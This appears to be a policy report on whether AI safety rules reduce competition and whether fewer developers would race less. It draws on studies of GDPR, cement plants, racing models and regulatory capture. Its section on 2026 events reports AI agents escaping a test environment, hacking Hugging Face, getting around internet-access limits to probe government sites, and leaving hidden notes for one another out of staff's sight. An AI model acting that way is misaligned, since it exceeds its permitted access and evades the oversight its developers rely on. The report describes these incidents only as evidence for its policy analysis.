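The designation clearly helped keep competitors out, but it did not create the concentration. The same three agencies had been rating bonds for decades before 1975. Congress replaced the informal system with open registration in 2006, and about ten agencies now have the status, yet the original three still account for roughly 95% of outstanding ratings. Investors like to compare bonds on a familiar scale, which protects established agencies without help from the SEC.

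Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew from a minor rating agency into a serious competitor, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained more of the market, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This supports the view that competition lowers standards, at least where the companies being rated choose and pay the agency. But three competitors were enough for standards to fall a long way. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its highest rating in 2006.

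## What did privacy and pollution rules do to entry?

Researchers studying drugs and banking find it hard to separate the effect of a rule from other changes at about the same time. The effects of two other rules are easier to isolate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data, became enforceable on 25 May 2018, and researchers have detailed records of websites, apps and investments from just before and after. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act made it more expensive to open a cement plant but hardly changed the cost of running one, so economists could study the cost of entry by itself. Both rules probably kept some newcomers out, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers.

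### Websites drop their smaller suppliers

Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. These vendors usually receive some personal data, so under GDPR each one adds to a website's legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how websites reacted. Their software visited more than 27,000 popular websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each home page contacted. It did this 14 times, starting two days before the GDPR deadline and ending in December 2018.

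A week after the deadline, the average website used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so a gradual industry trend is unlikely to explain it.

Small vendors lost a larger share of their customers than big ones did. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for all vendors rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors, whom privacy regulators had criticized most, it rose by 25%.

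Google's share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, because although Google lost customers, other vendors lost more. The share of websites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% to 72%. Websites that had used both Google's main advertising service and a competitor's, and dropped only one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

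Concentration rose because of websites' choices about which vendors to keep. Hardly any vendors closed, and the largest to disappear completely from websites with mainly European users had served only 101 of them. This is evidence against compliance costs as the cause, even though a large vendor can spread its legal bills over more customers. Johnson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the websites' choices, but could not tell them apart. Websites may have thought that a big vendor was more likely to obey the law, or that regulators would pursue the vendor rather than its customers. Or Google's services may have been better, so that a website that had to drop two vendors dropped the two it would miss least. The study does cast doubt on another theory, that users more readily consent to sharing data with companies they know, because concentration rose about equally on websites with and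 without a standard tool for asking consent.

By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors per website and overall concentration had returned to roughly their pre-GDPR levels. Advertising was the main exception, with 6% fewer vendors per website and 6% more concentration than before GDPR. The later figures are harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and the study has no unaffected websites for comparison. Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Concentration rose again around the introduction of a new industry consent standard in 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in 2021, both of which probably made websites take the law more seriously.

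### Old apps and new apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

The first of these findings is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing apps that developers had not updated, a policy it had announced in December 2017. More than a month before GDPR took effect, over 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, which looks more like a mass removal by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after GDPR, much as it had before.

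Janßen and colleagues also found that 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. They saw this as a sign that GDPR had affected developers everywhere, but Google's purge would have produced the same pattern.

The fall in new apps is better evidence, because new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's purge cannot explain. The decline began before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, since an app launched in 2017 would soon have to comply, but they may also have been running out of easy ideas. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had finished an app and then chosen not to launch it. That seems too few to explain a drop of half, although the survey could not reach people who had already given up making apps.

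The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3%. The apps that developers never launched may have been a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The drop in entry therefore seems to have prevented successful and unsuccessful apps in similar proportions, which suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed. The same could happen in AI. Investors cannot easily tell which of ten small developers will become a serious competitor to the leaders, so a rule that deters all ten may also deter a future competitor.

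The study also illustrates how a rule can appear to make companies more careful when it has only changed which ones remain. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive data, such as location or contacts, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter of GDPR taking effect, compared with 15.6% of other apps. If half of all apps asked for such access beforehand, these exits would reduce the share to about 45% even if no developer changed anything. New apps did become less intrusive. About 50% of those launched before GDPR asked for sensitive access, compared with 44% of those launched afterwards, but part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

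### Investors pull back

A rule can also prevent entry by discouraging investors from funding new companies. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied this in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), using records of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared the change in the number of European deals with the change in the United States, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both markets equally. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% for companies no more than three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months. It had been much smaller between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when the law became enforceable.

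The 26% fall measures European deals relative to American ones, so Europe may have lost less than a quarter of its deals. Suppose each market has 100 deals a month and investors move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States 110, a relative fall of 18%, although Europe has lost only 10%.

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States. The 13% fall in deals led by European investors was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, presumably because a local partner could better judge whether a startup was obeying the law.

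Jia and colleagues attribute much of the decline to uncertainty. GDPR states broad principles, and courts had not yet settled what they meant. Many startups depended on large platforms such as Google or Apple, which did not explain how they would comply until around the deadline. Investors therefore could not tell whether a startup's product was legal or how much it would cost to fix.

### The cost of opening a cement plant

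*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examines the cement industry, which has few companies and expensive plants. Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant. The typical US regional market has about four competitors.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every cement plant to get an operating permit, which cost $5 million to $10 million by the industry's estimates. A company building a new plant also had to spend another $5 million to $10 million on additional environmental studies and tests. The government took 12 years to finalize the new emission limits, so running costs barely changed. Companies opened 15 plants in the decade or so before the amendments and only four in the years Ryan studied afterwards.

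Companies do not publish everything they spend on entering a market, so Ryan inferred the cost from their behavior, in four steps.

1. Data on prices and output show how much profit a plant earns, given its own capacity and that of its competitors.
2. Two decades of records show how often companies open, expand or close plants in different circumstances.
3. Simulations that combine these patterns give the profit a new plant can expect over its lifetime.
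4. The cost of entry must then be high enough to explain why companies entered so rarely. If a new plant promises $100 million and almost nobody builds one, entry must cost most companies more than $100 million.

By this method, the average cost of entry, not counting the plant's production capacity, rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million. A plant that makes 1.5 million tons a year needs about $350 million of capacity, so the increase was about 8% of the total. It could still deter many companies, because only those with unusually low entry costs were likely to build, and the chance that a company's entry cost was below $50 million fell from 9.6% to 3.8%.

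The estimated increase of about $40 million is at least four times what the industry thought the extra studies and tests would cost. Delays and the risk of refusal, which are not part of the cost of tests, could account for some of the gap. But the method also counts anything else that discouraged entry after 1990 as a higher entry cost, and it relies on only 19 plant openings. In *Technology and Market Power*, Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023) attribute the industry's growing concentration to a new type of kiln, and find that cement prices did not rise between 1974 and 2019. Their findings make it harder to blame the amendments for the whole decline in entry, but they do not rule out the effect Ryan found. That effect raises prices by only about 2%, which cheaper production could easily hide.

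### Why a compliance bill can miss the damage

Ryan then simulated a regional market with two established companies and two that might enter, using the entry costs from before and after the amendments. With the higher costs, the market had four competitors in 78 of 200 years, down from 132. Buyers lost about $63 million in present value. The larger of the two established companies gained $33 million because it faced less competition. Even after paying $10 million for its permit, it would have been better off than before the amendments.

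This gain is different from the one in the free-entry model, where a rule costs every company the same and the survivors profit because a competitor leaves. An established cement company could gain even if no competitor left, because it never had to pay the higher cost of entry. When Ryan simulated a market with no established companies, producers as a group lost about $11 million, because every company had to pay that cost.

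Adding up companies' compliance spending would miss most of this. The four plants that opened after 1990 spent at most $40 million in total on the additional studies and tests. Plants that were never built spent nothing, so if a rule kept out every newcomer, newcomers' recorded compliance costs would be zero. A study of the established plants would count only the cost of their permits and would suggest that the amendments had hurt the plants' owners, although the largest owners had probably gained.

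In the simulated market, buyers and companies lost a total of about $30 million. Multiplying that by the country's 27 regional markets gives a loss of at least $810 million. Ryan calculates that the government's estimate of $5 million per plant leaves out at least $300 million of this loss. The margins of error are wide, and none of these figures includes the benefit of cleaner air, which may have been worth far more.

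Published estimates of what AI safety rules would cost similarly omit the total that a new developer must spend before it can sell anything. Including that figure would make them more useful for predicting entry.

### Which features of a rule keep newcomers out

GDPR applied to almost all companies and spare-time app developers that handled Europeans' personal data. Frontier AI laws cover very few developers, so the halving of new apps after GDPR is a poor guide to how those laws would affect entry. It would be a better guide to the effects of a law covering every company that adapts an open-weight model.

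Cement is closer to frontier AI in its high costs and few competitors. But distance protects a cement company from most foreign producers, while anyone with an internet connection can use a Chinese model. Even in cement, imports almost doubled between 1990 and 1998. So an American developer would gain less than a cement company from a rule that kept out new American competitors, unless the rule also applied to foreign models. And if each new model needs approval, established developers also face the cost, which the owners of existing cement plants avoided.

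A rule is therefore most likely to reduce entry if newcomers must pay a cost that established companies have already paid or never have to pay. For example, an AI law could require a special licence for new data centers but exempt existing ones. The exemption would give companies that had already invested the same advantage that the owners of existing cement plants had, even though it might look like a reasonable concession.

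Unclear requirements also deter newcomers, as the fall in European venture deals suggests. An established AI developer can keep earning money while its lawyers negotiate with the regulator, but a startup depends on investors, who may wait until the requirements are clear.

Rules that make customers liable for their suppliers' violations can favor big companies even if small ones comply just as well. If a hospital could face a fine because an AI model mishandled a patient's records, it might choose a model from OpenAI or Google because that choice would be easier to defend. A small developer could pass every required test and still lose the sale. Subsidizing its testing would not solve that problem, but a government certificate protecting the hospital from liability might.

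The way regulators calculate fines may also affect entry. GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Websites with a small share of European users cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European users, perhaps because they risked the same fine for much less European business. A foreign AI developer with few customers in a country might respond to a similar penalty by not selling there. The country would then have fewer competing models, even though no developer had closed.

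## Would fewer AI developers race less?

Two companies can race as hard as five if they are nearly level. In several models of racing, the gap between the leader and its closest rival matters more than the number of developers, so the effect of a company leaving depends on which one it is. Research on banks found almost no relationship, on average, between competition and stability, and the evidence on AI is still mostly theoretical.

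### A race between two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main elements.

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
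- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.
- Information is what the teams know about capability before they choose how safe to be. They may know nothing, only their own capability, or everyone's.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. Suppose n teams know nothing about capability, and one of them considers reducing its safety by a small amount, ε.

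1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s on average from its own AI and s(1 − e) from an equally safe rival's.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces a greater risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

With n teams, a team's gain from reducing its safety level s equals its expected loss when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the probability is 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

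The formulas for all three kinds of information give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Five teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. All teams take full precautions when they know nothing, skill matters a lot and enmity is low. In the right-hand columns, this holds for up to eight teams.

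If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the winner of a two-team race has cut safety 14% of the time, and a third of those cases end in disaster. With five teams, the winner has cut safety 24% of the time, but only a sixth of those cases end in disaster. This is because only weak teams cut safety, and the best of five teams is rarely very weak, so when it does cut safety, it usually cuts only a little.

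AI companies publish test scores and sell their models to one another's customers, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are. The bottom row therefore probably describes them best, and there the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win by choosing a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ instead of s(1 − e), so it gains only if Δ is less than se. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one that is 0.5 ahead chooses 0.5.

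More teams raise the danger here because the top two of five random teams tend to be closer in capability than two random teams. But compliance costs do not remove teams at random. If they drove out the three weakest of the five, the top two would be as close as before, and the probability of disaster would stay at 83% instead of falling to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a safety floor, but adding one to the case where teams know nothing is easy. Suppose µ and e are 1 and the law requires a safety level of at least 0.4. All five teams then choose 0.4, which reduces the probability of disaster from 80% to 60%. If three teams leave, the other two choose 0.5, and the probability falls to 50%. The direct effect of the floor is 20 percentage points, and the effect of having fewer teams is 10. If the law requires 0.6 instead, the probability is 40% with either two teams or five,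 so having fewer teams has no effect.

In the model, developers compete in one race that ends when someone wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a careless company in fifth place can also do harm.

### When two companies are enough

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a race between just two companies. Each can release its model immediately or spend a period testing it first. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market later, for example because its users' data improve the model or because switching is inconvenient. The two models may also share flaws, since developers tend to build on similar methods.

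Suppose that 55% of models are unsafe and that testing finds every flaw. A company with no competitor would earn $1 billion per period from a safe model, but an unsafe one would cost it $1 billion in liability before it withdrew the model. If the two companies coordinated, they would both test first, because an untested release would lose $100 million on average.

Now suppose they compete and, if both models are safe, a company that releases first keeps 80% of the market instead of half. If the models share all their flaws, both are safe 45% of the time. Being first is then worth 30% of $1 billion, times 45%, or $135 million. That is more than the expected loss of $100 million, so each company releases without testing, whatever the other does. Neither gets ahead, and each expects to earn $175 million instead of the $225 million it would expect if both waited.

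If the flaws are unrelated, both models are safe only about 20% of the time, and being first is worth about $61 million, which is too little for a company to release alone. But if its rival releases too, the two share the market and the first-period loss, so each loses only $50 million in that period. Each company therefore releases if it expects the other to, and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out. Shared flaws make a race more likely because a head start is most valuable when the rival's model is also safe.

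In the same model, companies can release early too rarely if testing is unreliable and a rival's release reveals flaws in a company's own AI system. Suppose the companies' systems share all their flaws, 60% of systems are unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe ones, and the first company to release keeps only 60% of the market. If both wait, each expects to earn $92 million. If one releases early, it expects to earn $40 million, while its rival learns from the result and expects to earn $160 million. An early release by one company would raise their combined expected earnings from $184 million to $200 million, but neither goes first because it would expect to earn less itself.

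This second problem matters less if an unsafe model could cause a catastrophe. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when both companies wait, if the harm to society is large enough and the future does not count for much more than the present. They also assume that harm stops when a company withdraws its model, but a company cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

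They propose dealing with a race in two steps. The first is to make a company pay for a share of the harm from an unsafe model equal to its share of the benefit from a safe one. If a safe model earns its developer $1 billion and gives consumers another $2 billion of benefit, the developer gets a third of the total. It should then pay for a third of the harm from an unsafe model, or $10 billion if the harm is $30 billion. A small company might go bankrupt before paying that much, which would weaken its incentive to avoid the harm.

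Setting liability correctly makes the companies' joint interest match society's, but each may still want to get ahead of the other. The second step is therefore to reduce the advantage of being first and the number of shared flaws. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, and better access to computing power and data for academic researchers, who might develop different methods. If that is not enough, they think direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act may be justified.

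None of these remedies depends on having fewer companies, and support for open-weight models could bring in more. The analysis shows that reducing a field to two companies would not reliably end a race. It covers at most two companies, so it can't show whether five would race harder than two.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In economists' studies of patent races, the effect of more competitors depends on when companies commit their money. Glenn Loury found in 1979 that each company spends less on research when it has more rivals, if it must commit the money at the start. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde found the opposite in 1980 for companies that pay as they go and can stop once somebody wins. Frontier AI developers do some of both, since they commit to data centers years ahead but can change their experiments every week.

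The distance between competitors has a clearer effect on how hard they race. In a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, companies go through several stages to reach a prize. They work hardest when they are level, and once a gap opens, the leader works harder than the follower. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that even a small lead can make a follower give up, unless the follower can jump ahead.

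Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested a related idea in *Competition and Innovation* in 2005. They compared British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They argue that companies at the same technological level innovate to escape competition, while a company far behind sees little profit in catching up if competition is fierce. The curve was steeper in industries where companies were closer in technology. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

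This research is about how hard companies try to innovate, and a company can spend more on R&D without doing less safety testing. But if companies work harder to get ahead when they are level with their competitors, they are probably also more reluctant to wait for safety tests.

### Competition among the companies that use AI

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose reputation or face fines when this happens, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training to make it happen less often.

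An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. That gives it a reason to spend more on safety than would maximize the agencies' combined profit. Suppose doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, and the agencies' services are moderately similar. In Tsoy's formulas, each agency then uses about 53% more safety training than would maximize combined profit if there are five agencies, and about 15% more if there are two.

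However, each agency uses about 17% less safety training when there are five than when there are two, because it sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent. With many agencies, the provider may take over the safety training, since one improvement to its model helps all of them. But it may still do too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit.

In this model, a safety floor raises spending on safety, although a very strict one could make the provider leave the market. Tsoy lists several limits, including the assumptions that all the agencies are alike, enforcement is perfect and accidents are never catastrophic. The model also has only one provider, so it leaves out racing between AI developers. It mainly supports the narrower point that competition can favor safety when companies pay for their own accidents.

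### Which departures would change the race

Suppose two frontier developers are two weeks apart and a third is six months behind the leader. If a minimum safety standard drives out the third, each of the other two still risks losing ground to the other by testing for an extra month. The same is true if the standard drives out fifty small companies that adapt open-weight models. If it drives out the second developer instead, the leader's nearest rival is six months behind, so the leader can test for an extra month and still release first.

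Compliance costs are more likely to drive out small developers than close rivals at the frontier. Strict security for model weights, for example, is a much heavier burden for a company with a small research budget. Companies level at the frontier tend to have similarly large budgets, so a cost that one can bear will rarely drive out another. A close follower might still leave if a regulator refuses to approve the single model it depends on, or if its investors lose patience.

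Some expensive precautions give large developers little advantage. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that this raises the barrier to entry. But a developer with a tenth of the computing to monitor would pay roughly a tenth as much, so the cost of building the monitoring system is probably a more serious obstacle for a newcomer.

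The leader might not slow down even if a close follower leaves the market. A foreign rival could be almost as close, and the leader could use its advantage to get further ahead instead of testing more. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company with no competitor still releases without testing if it expects to profit from it. The follower may also become more reckless before it leaves. A developer that expects a new law to close it has little future profit to protect, so it may rush out one last model, much as a bank in that position may take more risks.

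### How the leading companies behaved in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best recent evidence on racing at the frontier. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety policy required.

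On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Product work and smaller training runs continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a total.

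OpenAI did this without waiting for its closest rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's decision is hard to reconcile with the simplest racing models, in which a company nearly level with its rival takes almost no precautions. But OpenAI had reasons to be careful that those models leave out. It had just suffered an embarrassing accident, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of its senior safety staff had recently left.

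OpenAI paused training again in September, after an AI agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that the incident happened on 20 September, that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and that the company would not restart the training run involved.

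Anthropic slowed down too. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training after its models reached outside systems during tests. In November it delayed initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

The leading companies therefore took more precautions even though no major rival had left and no binding law required a pause. That counts against the idea that racing will ease only if the field shrinks. Having few serious rivals may still have made it easier for OpenAI to pause, but nobody can observe what it would have done if it had had ten.

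Events in the months before the pauses give less reason to trust a small field. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had left one another secret notes for months on a message board its staff didn't know about. OpenAI acknowledged that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Having few competitors had not led it to monitor all its work closely, though it may have misjudged the risk rather than rushed.

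The pauses were also voluntary. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compares the situation in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He notes, however, that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure.

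### Easier agreements, fewer checks

A small group can agree to slow down more easily than a large one. In the textbook model of a cartel, n companies share a profit equally as long as they all keep their agreement. A company that breaks it takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. With two companies, cheating brings in twice a company's usual share, so the agreement holds if each values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With five, it brings in five times the usual share, so each must value next year's profit at least 80% as much as this year's.

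This reasoning is weaker if one release could give a company a permanent lead, because the punishment would come too late. The companies must also be able to tell whether someone is cheating. Inspecting the data centers of three companies is easier than inspecting those of thirty, but an inspector still needs to know what the computers are doing. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that developers should start building tools for coordinating a slowdown across companies and countries. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law unless a government approves the arrangement.

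An agreement among the leading American developers would not bind Chinese developers. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI, but Condon reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes". In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that the most advanced cyber capabilities will not stay limited to a few American companies for long. If so, an agreement that depends on there being few developers may have to be renegotiated often.

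A small field also makes it more likely that many users suffer the same failure at once. Suppose each AI model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independent of the others. If two models each serve half of all hospitals, the chance that at least half of the hospitals are affected in the same year is almost 10%. If ten models each serve a tenth, the chance is less than one in 10,000. The average number of affected hospitals is the same in both cases, but when many are affected at once, patients have fewer places to go. The benefit of ten models largely disappears if they are all adaptations of the same open-weight model.

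With fewer developers, there are also fewer people in a position to notice and report a problem. A safety researcher who thinks an employer is careless can pressure it by threatening to join a competitor, and Freedman argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. That threat is weaker if only two companies offer the same work. Outside evaluators can replace some of this scrutiny. For example, Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. But an evaluator that depends on two or three developers for access and income may find it harder to criticize any of them.

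## Are the largest AI companies seeking safety rules to keep rivals out?

Most of the largest AI companies opposed the first serious safety bills in the United States, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the bills to protect them from rivals. Anthropic supported several bills, but those cost little to comply with and mostly exempted small developers. There is a stronger case that the leading companies were trying to keep rivals out in 2026, when they sought permission to agree on a slower pace of development and planned a private body to write safety standards.

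### The accusation

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies shape the rules or regulator that govern them to serve their own interests. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of it since 2025. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes the charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which then eliminate startups and open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

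In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, calls the leading American developers a cartel, arguing that they want to bend competition law, set safety standards for everyone else and decide how fast the technology advances. Gomez's precedents include the three approved credit-rating agencies and a European antitrust exemption that carmakers won in 1985. The carmakers argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

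The accusation is strongest when the requests are considered together, since any one of them might be harmless alone. Suppose the law requires outside testing, a private body run by three leading developers decides which tests count, and an antitrust exemption lets the same three agree on when to release new models. A newcomer would have to pass tests chosen by its competitors, while those competitors coordinated their release schedules.

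The critics disagree about what should happen instead. Sacks opposes any new agency, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and expects it to handicap the United States against China. His approach would leave no minimum safety standard. Gomez wants guardrails but doesn't want the biggest companies to write them. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who write against monopolies, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their paper *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) offers a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants the government to enforce the rules, which might produce a stricter standard than the companies want. He cites former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already do much more.

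Some critics have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, and Sacks is a technology investor. These interests are no reason to dismiss the arguments of the critics or of Anthropic, which also has an interest.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler set out the standard economic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things for an industry that companies cannot do for themselves, such as banning newcomers. Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million buyers $2 each. Each company will gladly pay for lobbyists, while a buyer will probably never hear of the rule. Politicians need money and votes, so they tend to give the companies what they want.

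Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He also examined state limits on truck weight in the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed less. Even after allowing for the quality of the roads, both patterns suggest that the strength of the interested groups influenced the rules.

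AI fits only part of Stigler's theory. There are few leading developers, and each has a lot at stake, as the theory requires. But the companies that a strict rule might exclude are also rich and organized, and large investors in startups can pay for lobbyists too. The theory then predicts a fight between two well-funded groups, which is roughly what has happened.

Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why self-interested companies often have sincere allies. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because they closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to offer. The moral case for a law can still be right when it has both kinds of supporters, but the sincerity of some of them is weak evidence about who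 will profit.

### Amodei's and Kahn's replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited exemptions based on revenue or training cost in two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and stricter tests for frontier models than for less capable ones. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. Lawfare has noted that Amodei has repeatedly called for sparing developers that are not at the frontier.

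California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents.

Exempting small companies from safety rules is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that wanted to keep rivals out would lose nothing by sparing businesses too small to threaten it. A better test is how a proposal treats a developer a few months behind the leaders. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that Anthropic would limit the pace of development only for the very best models and would not restrict companies that are catching up. Anthropic would lose part of its lead under such a rule, so the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out. But Amodei also wants strong security for the weights of advanced models, which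 would take a much larger share of a follower's research budget than of Anthropic's.

Kahn argues that industries with safety rules still have plenty of competitors. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must obey food safety and labor laws. Kahn accepts that chains probably find compliance easier than small restaurants do, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules. The car industry is more concentrated, but Kahn says regulation is not the main reason.

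Restaurants are a poor comparison for frontier AI developers because they cost so little to open that thousands can operate in one city. Drug companies are a closer comparison, and Thomas's study found that the largest gained sales under strict approval rules while small companies' research suffered. Kahn's examples show that competition can survive safety rules, but they don't rule out that the leading companies profit from those rules.

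### What the companies asked for in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked in June for AI rules like those for aircraft, including the outside testing and the government power to block releases that Anthropic's framework recommends. He wrote that transparency laws had been the right choice in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance.

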